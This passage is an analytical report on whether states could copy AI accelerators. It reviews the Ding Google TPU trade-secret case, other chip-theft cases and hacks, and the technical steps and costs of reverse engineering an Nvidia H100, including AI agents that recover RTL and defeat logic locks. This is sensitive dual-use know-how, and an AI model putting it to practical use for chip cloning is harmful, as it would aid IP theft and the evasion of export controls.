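Ding's claims to investors are poor evidence of what the files made possible. He said he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's supercomputer. But prosecutors accused him of lying to investors about his credentials, and an FBI agent testified that he had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had named as a reference, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

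In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding was uploading more files, this time from China. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the same month he downloaded the earlier documents to his own computer. Google locked him out at the end of December, after learning that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

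### What the Google files contained

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) had four counts. Two concerned "chip architecture and software design specifications" for versions 4 and 6 of the TPU, one concerned Google's GPU systems, and one concerned the cluster management software. The department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) replaced these with seven categories.

| Category | Contents | Subject |
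|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction sets, protocols, internal specifications and "implementation level details" for the four main components of the TPU | Chip |
| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | Chip and system |
| 3 | Design documents for the software that manages TPUs | Software |
| 4 | Design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems | System |
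| 5 | Design documents for the software that manages GPUs | Software |
| 6 | Design specifications for a chip component of Google's SmartNIC | Chip |
| 7 | Design documents for the SmartNIC's networking software | Software |

The first category is the most relevant to a chip designer. The TPU has four main components: the TensorCore, which does most of the arithmetic; the SparseCore, which speeds up calculations in which most of the values are zero; the interface to the HBM; and the links between TPUs. An instruction set lists the operations a chip can carry out, so it would help both engineers building a similar chip and programmers writing a compiler for it.

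A SmartNIC is a network card that takes over networking work from a server's main processor. Google's version contains a proprietary component that moves data quickly across large networks. Training a large model requires thousands of accelerators to exchange results constantly, so a state that made its own accelerators would still need something comparable.

The two GPU categories contain no GPU designs. Google buys its GPUs from another company, presumably Nvidia, and designs the machines that hold them, including the power supply, cooling and network connections. Documents about these machines would help someone build a data centre but not a GPU.

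Neither indictment mentions RTL, a netlist or a layout. Prosecutors would have had good reason to mention such files if they had found them, because a chip's source code is easier to present to a jury as a valuable secret than a specification that overlaps with published patents. The phrase "implementation level details" leaves some doubt, because it could cover fragments of RTL that an engineer pasted into a specification to explain how a block works. It could equally refer to buffer sizes, register addresses and signal timing, which are normal contents of a detailed specification.

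The way Ding copied the documents also makes it unlikely that he had a complete design. He pasted text and diagrams into a note-taking application and turned the notes into PDF files. A layout could not be copied this way, because it is an enormous file of coordinates that only design software can use. RTL could be, because it is text, but the trade secrets filled a little over 2,000 pages. At 50 lines a page, that is about 100,000 lines, even if every page contained only code. A complete modern accelerator with its tests probably needs many times more.

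Ding was also a software engineer who worked mainly on GPUs, and he may never have had access to the TPU's RTL. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), his lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents. Prosecutors maintained that only people whose jobs required it had access to the trade secrets. If the defence was right about some of the documents, those were very unlikely to be RTL, because a chip company would hardly give its whole staff access to it.

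Reuters called some of the material "chip blueprints", which suggests a layout, but the charges don't support that reading. Ding almost certainly took architecture documents and software designs, with at most fragments of RTL. The judge's later rulings depended on Ding's intent, so they did not settle what kind of design material he took.

Architecture documents still have some value. Google did not announce its sixth-generation TPU until May 2024. If "version 6" in the first indictment means that chip, Ding had specifications for a product that no competitor could yet examine. Engineers who knew what Google had changed since version 4, and why, could avoid many mistakes in planning a similar chip, but they would still have to write the RTL and complete every step after it.

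### What the experts disagreed about

Experts for the two sides disagreed about how useful the documents were. Prosecutors, summarising their own experts' evidence, said the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google more than ten years (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). The defence expert told the jury that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the documents and that they had minimal value to competitors (Eslinger, *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told*, 2026).

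Much of this evidence is compatible, because documents can save a team a great deal of work and still be far from enough to reproduce the product. The two sides did disagree about the documents' value to a competitor, but both were arguing about the supercomputer as a whole. Much of Google's decade went into software, networks and data centres, so the prosecution's phrase can't be used to estimate the time saved on a chip.

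The defence also argued that money mattered more than knowledge. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that in her opening statement, Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich compared the documents to one piece of a complex puzzle and attributed their value to the billions of dollars Google had put into its infrastructure. This argument is good for a start-up that was still looking for investors, but weaker for a government in breakout, which might have the billions but too few people who know how a system of this size fits together.

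### Conviction, acquittal and sentence

On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. He faced one count of trade-secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories. To prove theft, prosecutors had to show that Ding meant to benefit someone other than Google. To prove espionage, they also had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one.

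Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The espionage counts had a timing problem. Ding had finished his main uploads by the spring of 2023, but the evidence of his interest in Chinese state bodies dated from that September or later. Chhabria told prosecutors at a hearing that it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October, as Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports. Prosecutors answered that Ding had planned from early on to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese government. They also pointed to his downloads in December 2023, but Chhabria doubted that moving files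 he had already stolen to another device could count as a new theft.

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he said there had been no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to hand over secrets to anyone in it. He said the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria called it a rare case of a jury convicting without sufficient evidence on one element of the crime, according to Miller's *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (2026).

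The acquittal makes it less likely that a government organised the theft, but it has little bearing on whether a government could have used the files. A state that decided on breakout could buy or demand them from a start-up founder years after the theft, and the founder's intentions when copying them would not affect how useful they were to the state's engineers.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. By comparison, Chen Li-ming received ten years in Taiwan for obtaining TSMC's etching data.

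The restitution does not reliably indicate what the files were worth. Zhisuan had no product that took sales from Google, and Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Prosecutors did not have to prove otherwise, because the crime was complete once Ding took the files with the necessary intent.

### Phone processor files opened in Iran

A second American case involving Google chips has not yet produced a verdict. In February 2026 a grand jury in California indicted three engineers, all originally from Iran, who lived together in San Jose: Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2026) accuses them of taking trade secrets about mobile processors from Google and from an unnamed "Company 2" that sells processors under the name Snapdragon, a Qualcomm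 brand.

The Google files concern Tensor, the main processor in Google's Pixel phones. Tensor is a different product from the TPU, despite the similar name. According to the charges, the files included architecture and design specifications for the chip's security and encryption hardware, materials for evaluating that hardware before manufacture, and analyses of how an attacker might defeat it. They also included training materials about other parts of the chip, such as its machine-learning accelerator. The files from Company 2 specified the architecture of its Snapdragon chips and their microarchitecture, the internal arrangement with which a processor carries out its instructions.

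Prosecutors say that Samaneh Ghandali sent more than 300 Google files to a messaging service based outside the United States between August 2021 and July 2023, and that Soroor Ghandali sent more than 35 during an internship in 2022. Google documents, or traces of them, later turned up on work laptops that other technology companies had given Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali. The indictment also alleges false declarations to Google and efforts to delete evidence.

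The allegations about Iran are fairly narrow. The night before the couple travelled there in December 2023, someone used Samaneh Ghandali's phone to take about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen, which showed confidential information about Snapdragon chips. During the trip, someone used her laptop to open at least 19 photographs of Khosravi's work screens. Khosravi also opened or downloaded other confidential Company 2 documents, some containing trade secrets.

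The charging papers name no person, company or government body in Iran that received anything, and the indictment does not allege that the Iranian state has the files. Readers could easily infer otherwise from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, whose headline refers to the transfer of data to "unauthorized locations, including Iran". The 14 counts are one of conspiracy, twelve of theft or attempted theft and one of obstruction, and none is for economic espionage. Khosravi pleaded not guilty in March, according to Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets*, and the law presumes all three defendants innocent.

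If the charges are true, the defendants took specifications, as Ding did. Documents about a phone's security hardware would be more useful for breaking into the phone than for manufacturing its processor. The accelerator in a phone is also small, and training materials about it would fall far short of a design for a data-centre chip.

At least one American prosecution involves material from a later stage of design. The U.S. Department of Justice charged a former Broadcom engineer with stealing test plans, specifications and verification environment files for a family of Broadcom chips. A verification environment is the software that feeds test cases to the RTL and checks the results. Prosecutors alleged that the engineer repeatedly used the material during the first nine months at a new employer. The allegation is plausible because test plans are useful even to a team designing a different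 chip. They describe the situations in which experienced engineers expect bugs, and a competitor can write its own tests for them.

### The intrusions at AMD, Nvidia and NXP

Ding and the Broadcom engineer could take only what their employers let them open, but an outsider who breaks into a chip company's network may reach the design files themselves. This seems to have happened to AMD. In December 2019, someone contacted the company claiming to have test files for some of its current and future graphics products. Some of the files appeared on the code-hosting site GitHub in early 2020, and AMD had the site remove them. The files reportedly concerned two graphics chips for personal computers, Navi 10 and Navi 21, and the graphics processor of Microsoft's Xbox Series X.

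The person who posted the files called them hardware source code and valued them at $100 million. In March 2020, AMD acknowledged that this person had other, unpublished files, but said the stolen material was not core to the competitiveness or security of its graphics products. Both descriptions could be accurate, since engineers test a block by running its RTL in simulation and often keep the code and tests together. AMD had reason to play down the loss, and the poster had reason to exaggerate it. The published files were probably real RTL for parts of the chips, but nobody has shown that they made up a complete design.

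In February 2022, Lapsus$, a group that extorted money and concessions from technology companies, broke into Nvidia's systems. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information and had begun to publish it. Lapsus$ claimed to have about a terabyte of data, but the archive it released was roughly 20 gigabytes. According to press reports, the archive included source code for DLSS, Nvidia's software for improving game images with a neural network.

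Lapsus$ also claimed to have Nvidia's hardware files and mentioned Verilog, one of the main languages for writing RTL. It threatened to publish the files unless Nvidia made its graphics drivers open source. Nvidia did not comply by the deadline, but the hardware files do not appear to have become public. Lapsus$ may have been bluffing about how much it had, or may have kept or sold the files. It is uncertain whether the files covered Nvidia's data-centre accelerators or only its gaming chips.

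The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in November 2023 that Chimera, a hacking group that security researchers associate with China, had access to NXP's network from late 2017 until early 2020. The group was looking for chip designs and copied some of NXP's intellectual property, but published nothing. NXP said that it had suffered no material damage and that the data was too complex to be easily used to replicate its products. NXP makes chips for cars, payment cards and industrial equipment, so even a complete set of its designs would probably contain no AI accelerator.

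Extortionists publish stolen files, or threaten to, to put pressure on a company. A government that wanted to build a chip would have good reason to stay quiet, and NXP's loss did not become widely known until more than three and a half years after the intrusion ended. The public record therefore probably underrepresents thefts by people who could use a chip design, relative to thefts by people who could not.

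### Why no copy has appeared

A complete copy sold on the open market would be fairly easy to recognise. Analysts could compare it with the original under a microscope, and it would contain the same design errors, much as SMIC's documents allegedly repeated TSMC's misspellings. Many enthusiasts test graphics chips in detail, so someone would probably have noticed if clones of AMD's or Nvidia's chips had been sold in volume.

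For Google's documents, the most likely reason is that they were incomplete. They contained no design that a factory could manufacture, and Zhisuan was a start-up without the staff or money to finish one. The FBI also carried out its searches only about six weeks after Ding presented the company to investors.

Incomplete files probably also explain part of the AMD case. Even the full RTL of a graphics core leaves out the partly analogue circuits that connect it to memory and to other chips. The RTL may also refer to IP blocks that AMD licensed from others, which whoever received the leak would have to replace. The thief would have needed a team of specialists just to find out what was missing.

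The lack of a willing factory was an even harder obstacle. TSMC made the two Navi chips on its 7-nanometre process, and Samsung made Nvidia's 2022 gaming chips on an 8-nanometre process. Both companies depend on the trust of customers such as AMD and Nvidia, so manufacturing a stolen design would be an enormous risk for them, and a group of hackers has no other manufacturer to use.

A state might have its own factory, but China's was ready too late for these files to be of much use. By 2022 SMIC was making small Bitcoin-mining chips on a 7-nanometre-class process similar to the one AMD used, but Huawei's first phone processor made on such a SMIC process did not appear until 2023. By then Navi 10 was four years old. It was a gaming chip without HBM or the dedicated matrix units that make an accelerator efficient, and China already had Huawei's own accelerator designs. Converting AMD's RTL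 to SMIC's design rules would have taken a lot of work and produced a chip worse at AI than the domestic alternative.

Missing software is the least convincing explanation, at least for an exact copy, which could run the software written for the original chip. AMD publishes much of the software for its graphics chips as open source, and anyone can download Nvidia's drivers. Missing software becomes a serious problem if the copier has to change the design to suit a coarser manufacturing process, because every change that a program can detect may require a change to the drivers or the compiler. The problem would have been worse for a copy based on Ding's files, which contained design documents for Google's software but apparently not the code.

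Hidden use is much harder to rule out. Engineers at another company could read AMD's RTL to see how it schedules memory requests, then write their own version. Their circuit would look different under a microscope, even though reading the RTL might have saved them months. In the Micron case, investigators found the copied design rules because they had the laptops and online accounts of the people involved. Nobody could have discovered the copying by examining a finished memory chip. A processor that a government makes only for its own data centres might never reach an outside laboratory.

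NXP seems the most likely case for this kind of use. The intruders stayed in its network for more than two years and published nothing, so they were presumably collecting information for somebody who wanted it. NXP argued that the data was too complex to be used to replicate its products. That may be true of whole chips, but an experienced team could still study and adapt individual circuits.

The absence of known copies is therefore good evidence that leaked processor files are not enough on their own to produce chips. It is weak evidence about breakout, because none of these leaks is known to have given a complete accelerator design to a government that had a suitable factory and no better design of its own. Such a government could also assign several hundred engineers to design the missing parts, which neither Ding nor Lapsus$ could do.

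## Reverse engineering a purchased AI chip

A state without stolen design files can still buy the chip and reverse engineer it, which means recovering its structure or logic from the finished product. To do this with Nvidia's H100, an accelerator introduced in 2022, engineers would take the processor apart layer by layer, photograph each layer, and work out from the images how its 80 billion transistors connect. Laboratories have done each of these steps on at least one chip, but nobody has published the netlist (the list of components and their connections) of a processor as large as the H100 with features as small.

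Opening the package and joining the images are routine. Evenly stripping layers only tens of nanometres thick from a whole die and reading the images without errors are much harder. The last stage, turning a netlist into code that people can understand, used to depend on scarce experts, but AI models can now do it cheaply for small circuits.

### Opening the package and removing the layers

The H100's processor die lies face down on a silicon base, next to stacks of HBM. Technicians take off the heat sink and any cover, then separate the die from the parts around it with acid, heat or a milling machine. They usually destroy one die by cutting through it to measure the thickness and material of every layer before removing the layers from another die.

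In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and concluded that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, because mistakes in preparing a sample are irreversible. A state could easily afford these samples, since fifty H100s would cost roughly $1.6 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. A broken chip is also often good enough to photograph.

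The most relevant public work on removing layers comes from RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics), a programme of the American intelligence agencies' research office for analysing complete 10-nanometre chips. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team worked from the back of the die, where the transistors are. Technicians ground the silicon down to less than 5 micrometres, then used an electron microscope to see how each region was doped and therefore which of the two types of transistor it held. Next, they used a reactive gas to remove the remaining silicon, which destroyed the transistors but left the insulation between them intact.

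An argon ion beam about 200 micrometres wide then wore the chip down one wiring layer at a time. Copper and glass normally wear away at different rates, so the team added water vapour to even out the rates. Each material also gives off its own ultraviolet light when ions hit it, so the operators could tell when they had reached the next metal layer and should stop to photograph it.

All this has to happen very evenly. The H100's die is about 28 millimetres across, and its thinnest layers are perhaps 30 nanometres thick. A sheet of paper with the same proportions would cover most of a football pitch. DiBattista and colleagues report nanometre uniformity across the full chip, except at small capacitors in the logic areas. These held an electric charge and wore away more slowly, so parts of the layer above stayed on them. The team planned to cancel the charge with a flood of electrons.

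Other evidence at these feature sizes covers smaller areas. Udelhoven, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Preparation, Imaging, and Design Extraction of the Front-End-of-Line and Middle-of-Line*, reconstructed the transistors and lowest connections in a large region of a 14-nanometre chip, and their layout matched the original design completely. The equipment maker Thermo Fisher Scientific advertises damage-free removal of layers from 5-nanometre chips and shows a square 200 micrometres wide. The H100's die has about 20,000 times the area of that square. The H100 is also made on a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which is a generation finer than the process used for the chips in RAVEN. The method therefore probably works on parts of an H100, but a clean result across the whole die would go beyond anything published.

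### How long the imaging takes

The finest wires on TSMC's 5-nanometre process repeat about every 28 nanometres, so each wire is about 14 nanometres wide. Pixels of 4 nanometres put three or four across a wire, which is close to the minimum for telling it from its neighbours. For a die of 814 square millimetres, this gives

814 mm² ÷ (4 nm × 4 nm) ≈ 51 trillion pixels per layer.

A scanning electron microscope moves a beam over the surface and measures one pixel at a time. At 20 nanoseconds per pixel, one layer takes about a million seconds, or 12 days. Failure-analysis engineers often assume a much longer 1.5 to 2 microseconds per pixel, because a shorter exposure collects fewer electrons and gives a noisier image. Some also assume pixels of 1 nanometre for the finest layer of a 14-nanometre chip. The fastest microscopes scan with up to 91 beams at once and cost millions of dollars.

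| Pixel size | Time per pixel | Beams | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 20 ns | 1 | 12 days |
| 4 nm | 20 ns | 91 | 3 hours |
| 4 nm | 2 µs | 1 | 3.2 years |
| 4 nm | 2 µs | 91 | 13 days |
| 1 nm | 20 ns | 91 | 2 days |
| 1 nm | 2 µs | 91 | 7 months |

A measured imaging speed suggests that the slower single-beam figure is the realistic one for an ordinary microscope. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues took about 36 hours to photograph 0.962 square millimetres of one layer of a 28-nanometre chip. At that speed, photographing one layer of the H100 would take about three and a half years.

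The upper layers can be photographed with larger pixels because their wires are wider. Suppose the die has 30 layers to photograph, counting the wires and the vertical connections between them (vias) separately. Ten need 4-nanometre pixels, ten need 8 and ten need 20. Doubling the pixel width cuts the number of pixels to a quarter, so at 20 nanoseconds a pixel, one beam would take 118, 29 and 5 days for the three groups. That is about five months in total, compared with nearly a year if every layer needed 4-nanometre pixels. With 91 beams, the work would take under two days at the same speed, or about five and a half months at 2 microseconds a pixel. The images would fill some 650 terabytes at one byte per pixel, which is a lot for a university but not for a state that plans to run AI data centres.

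These figures leave out the time between exposures. If each image is 4,096 pixels wide and high, a layer at 4 nanometres per pixel takes three million images. Each image takes a third of a second to expose, but moving the chip and letting it settle might take another second, which adds 35 days per layer. Neighbouring images must also overlap, and an overlap of a tenth in each direction adds nearly a quarter to the pixels. A microscope with 91 beams also spends less time moving the chip, because it captures 91 images before each move.

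Repetition in the design can save far more time than any of this. The full H100 die contains 144 copies of its main computing core. If the cores take up half the die, each measures about 2.8 square millimetres, and photographing one layer of one core takes about an hour at the fast setting or four days at the slow one. Caches and memory interfaces also repeat. The engineers would still need to photograph the long wires between the blocks, but these mostly run in the coarser upper layers. A well-funded laboratory could therefore photograph one copy of everything if it can prepare the surface.

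### Imaging with X-rays

X-rays pass through a chip, so in principle they can image it without anyone stripping away its layers. In ptychography, a beam scans the sample in overlapping spots, a detector records how each spot scatters the X-rays, and a computer reconstructs the structure from those patterns. Repeating this at many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

Mirko Holler and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland brought the method to chips, reaching a three-dimensional resolution of 14.6 nanometres. *High-resolution three-dimensional imaging of topological textures in single-diamond networks* (2023) cites this record for comparison with its own 11.2 nanometres on a different kind of sample. In 2024 Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the same institute reached 4 nanometres on a commercial chip of the 7-nanometre generation. They took many short exposures at each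 position instead of one long one, so they could correct for tiny movements of the beam, and used a reconstruction method that can handle samples ten times thicker than the depth in focus.

A resolution of 4 nanometres would be good enough for the H100, but the imaging would be too slow. The experiment recorded about 14,000 resolution elements a second, and collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Fattaruso in *Physics Today*. That comes to about two billion elements, or roughly 130 cubic micrometres. The lowest micrometre of wiring in an H100 has a volume of 814 million cubic micrometres, so imaging it at the same rate would take nearly 29,000 years. Fattaruso reports that upgrading the X-ray source could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, which would reduce the time for the H100 wiring to about 700 years.

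Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, acknowledge that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection. They propose exploiting the regular geometry of chips to take fewer measurements. To make imaging a whole die practical, this would have to reduce the number of measurements by a factor of several hundred.

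A related method, laminography, tilts the chip instead of turning it edge-on, so the die can stay flat and whole. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used it on a 16-nanometre chip. The reference image needed 2,000 scans of 200 positions each and had image elements of 27.2 nanometres, although the method had previously reached a resolution of 19 nanometres. Because the beam never hits the chip from some directions, the boundaries between layers stayed ambiguous, which is a serious problem when trying to find out which wires connect.

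These experiments also depended on a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator. A country may have one or none. Laboratory X-ray machines resolve much less detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a three-dimensional resolution of 77 nanometres without a synchrotron, nearly three times the spacing of the H100's finest wires. At present, a copier could use X-rays to help with the upper wiring layers or to check a doubtful spot on an undamaged die, but would need electron microscopes for the rest.

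### From images to a netlist

Software first uses the overlaps between images to join them into one large picture of each layer, then stacks the layers so that every via meets the wires above and below it. Small distortions add up across millions of images. Puschner and colleagues could not align their pictures with the layout just by shifting, turning and scaling them, because stitching errors had stretched the whole picture into a slight trapezoid. They corrected for this distortion, and the step is largely automatic today. On the H100, an error of 14 nanometres, half the spacing of the finest wires, would be enough to leave a via unconnected or connect it to the wrong wire.

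The software then has to classify each pixel as wire, via, gate or insulation. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) reports that neural networks do this better than older image processing, but noise, uneven image quality and complex structures still cause problems. A network trained on one chip often fails on another because the shapes, materials and contrast differ. Karadağ and colleagues expect that people will always have to correct some of the output by hand.

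Most logic consists of cells from the factory's gate library, so a reverse engineer has to identify each type of cell only once, for example by tracing its transistors and finding that they form a NAND gate. Software can then find every other copy. Tracing the wires between the cells gives the netlist. A state that already had TSMC's cell library, from a former customer or a thief, could skip identifying the cells.

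Puschner and colleagues ran the best-documented test of how reliably software recognises cells. They wanted to detect hardware Trojans, malicious changes that a factory might make to a customer's chip. A red team had four chips made, then secretly altered each chip's design file in ten places. In four of the ten places, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, and in the other six, the chip and the file had different cells. A blue team photographed the cell layer of each chip from the back and searched for the differences.

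| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Differences found, out of ten | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The three misses were all replaced cells on the finest chip. Contamination is also a bigger problem when cells are smaller. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. A clean room and a microscope built for chips would help.

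The blue team had a much easier task than someone copying an H100. It had a layout showing what should be in each place, which someone copying the chip would lack. It also looked at only one layer and did not trace any wires, and the most advanced chip it examined was several generations older than the H100.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images and found all the red team's changes by averaging many examples of each cell to remove noise. But on all four chips it also found pairs of cells that do different things and look the same from the back. Most pairs differ by a logical inversion. For instance, XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR outputs 1 when they match. The chip with the smallest features had the most such pairs. A copier could probably tell the cells apart from the wiring one layer up, but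 clearer images of the cell layer alone would not be enough to identify every gate.

Even a low error rate matters in a chip with so many transistors. If the software misread one transistor in a million, the H100's netlist would contain 80,000 mistakes, and one mistake can make a circuit useless. The repeated cores help here too, because dust falls in different places on each one. The copier can read three cores and accept the reading that at least two share. If each reading is wrong at a given point one time in a million, independently of the others, at least two will be wrong at the same point only about three times in a trillion. Majority voting doesn't correct errors that appear in the same place in all three cores, such as those caused by look-alike cells or by the capacitors that left residue in the RAVEN chip.

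How far the best laboratories have got is uncertain. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, Speith and colleagues, 2021) describes netlist extraction as well understood, with established techniques in industry. Karadağ and colleagues found that only four papers dealt with chips of 22 nanometres or below that use fin-shaped transistors, the type in the H100, and that none dealt with the newer type at 2 nanometres. Most of the published work concerned generations from 180 to 28 nanometres. Both surveys can be right, because the companies and intelligence agencies that do this work have little reason to publish it. A capable state can therefore do at least what the public record shows, though copying a whole H100 is probably not secretly routine.

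### From a netlist to readable code

A netlist describes billions of gates but not what each one is for. For example, a counter that goes up by one at each clock tick is a single line in RTL, `count <= count + 1`. After synthesis, it becomes scattered XOR and AND gates without names, and other circuits may share some of them.

Engineers recover the structure by grouping gates. Storage elements that share a control signal often hold the bits of one number. Logic that repeats with small variations for each bit is usually arithmetic, while logic that feeds back irregularly into a few storage elements tends to be a controller. If a group looks like an adder, a program can prove whether it is one. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces these methods from manual inspection to graph theory and machine learning. Until recently, though, the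 methods did not form a process that could run without experts.

AI models have begun to change this. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) gave language models netlists with all names removed and asked for compact RTL. It counted a result as a success only if a program proved that the RTL behaved exactly like the netlist and the RTL eliminated more than 60 per cent of the individual logic operations. The second condition prevented models from passing by copying the gates one by one.

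When a model received the whole netlist at once, it succeeded in 7 of 152 attempts. Efe and colleagues then cut the netlists into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines what one group of related registers will hold after the next clock tick. Separate AI agents rewrote the pieces, and the checking program either proved each rewrite correct or returned an example where it failed. This method succeeded in 88 of 119 runs. Cutting the netlist into pieces of similar size in other ways did not work, so the gain came from giving each agent a complete function, not just a smaller task.

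Most of these circuits had between about 40 and 3,400 gates. An earlier version of the method recovered a simplified Intel 80386 processor with 20,794 gates in one of two runs, and a run typically cost about $25. If the cost grew in proportion to size, one attempt at 100 million gates would cost around $120,000. Money would therefore hardly be an obstacle, but the proofs might be, because the time they take limits the size of design they can handle. The test netlists had no errors and used a single clock, whereas a netlist from microscope images of an H100 would have errors and more than one clock.

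*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on arithmetic, which makes up much of an accelerator. Its system recovered exact code for all 30 circuits in a standard competition set, including some that earlier programs could not solve. In one case the model's code failed the check, so the system tested inputs around a suspicious value. The circuit used 511 when two inputs added up to 511, but minus 512 when they added up to 512. The model then corrected its code to treat the ten-bit sum as a signed number. The 30 circuits contained no storage elements, which makes them simpler than the pipelined arithmetic units of a real accelerator.

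Both studies date from November 2026, and such methods may improve quickly. They could considerably reduce the number of specialists a state would need for the last stage, but they do not help with cleaning a chip's surface or sharpening an image.

### What engineers cannot read from the finished chip

A complete and correct netlist would be enough to clone the H100's logic, and a complete layout would also contain the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. As with a stolen layout, only a factory whose process matched TSMC's could use those shapes directly. Soviet and East German engineers could copy Western chips more easily during the Cold War because the features were large enough to see through an ordinary microscope.

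The copier would also have to do without several things that stolen files might include.

Reverse engineering a chip does not reveal the process recipe, for the same reasons that a teardown of SMIC's chip could not show how SMIC had made it. It does not reveal the PDK either. Measurements show how far apart Nvidia's engineers put the wires, but not how much closer the wires could have been before the chip failed. They also don't show how fast a transistor switches when hot, or how much transistors vary between wafers. Engineers can measure some of this with fine needles on exposed transistors, but a PDK is based on measurements of far more transistors than anyone could probe this way.

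The chip does not contain Nvidia's verification tests. A clone that behaved exactly like the original would not need them, but anyone who changed the design would have to write new ones. The patterns that a factory uses to find bad dies are easier to replace, because commercial software can generate many of them from a netlist.

An AI model made up the names in recovered RTL, but they may be good enough to work with. When Efe and colleagues asked a small model to make the same change in two circuits, it succeeded in ten of ten attempts from recovered RTL and seven of ten from the netlist. However, no program can recover the reasons behind a design from its gates. A buffer might have 64 entries because simulations showed that 48 were too few, or because an older chip had 64. An engineer who wants to shrink the chip for a coarser process needs to know which reason applies.

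Copying the wiring also would not reproduce everything in the chip. The H100 depends on firmware that Nvidia signs, and on settings and keys stored in the chip after manufacture. A reverse engineer can see the shapes of the partly analogue circuits that connect the chip to its HBM, but a copy would work at full speed only with transistors like TSMC's.

For most purposes, a state with its own chip designers would gain more from studying a few blocks than from copying the whole chip. Photographing one computing core is hundreds of times less work than photographing the whole die, and the core contains the matrix units that account for much of the H100's performance. Nvidia already publishes the general architecture, so the engineers could use the images to settle particular questions, such as how the core moves numbers from its memory to the matrix units without delays, and then write their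 own RTL.

### Disguised gates and locks

Designers can make a chip harder to copy. A camouflaged gate looks like one kind of gate but works as another, for example because some of its contacts do not connect. Logic locking adds inputs that must receive a secret key for the circuit to give correct results. Obfuscation rearranges the logic without changing what it does.

Efe and colleagues tested all three against their AI agents on small circuits. Obfuscation hardly helped, as the agents succeeded in 35 of 39 runs on obfuscated versions of three circuits. Locking worked better, and in eight runs the agents produced code for the locked circuit but never for the original. When the researchers asked a stronger model to guess the keys, it was right in 69 of 120 attempts, but an attacker with only the netlist could not tell the right guesses from the wrong ones. A different kind of lock, which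 opens after the right sequence of ordinary inputs, did badly because the sequence can be worked out from the gates. A small, cheap model found it in 52 of 60 attempts.

Someone who has bought the chip has an advantage over the attacker in these tests, who had no working copy. The buyer can feed the same inputs into a real H100 and into a simulation with the guessed key, and discard the guess if the outputs differ. Such locks should therefore be much less useful against a buyer than against a dishonest factory.

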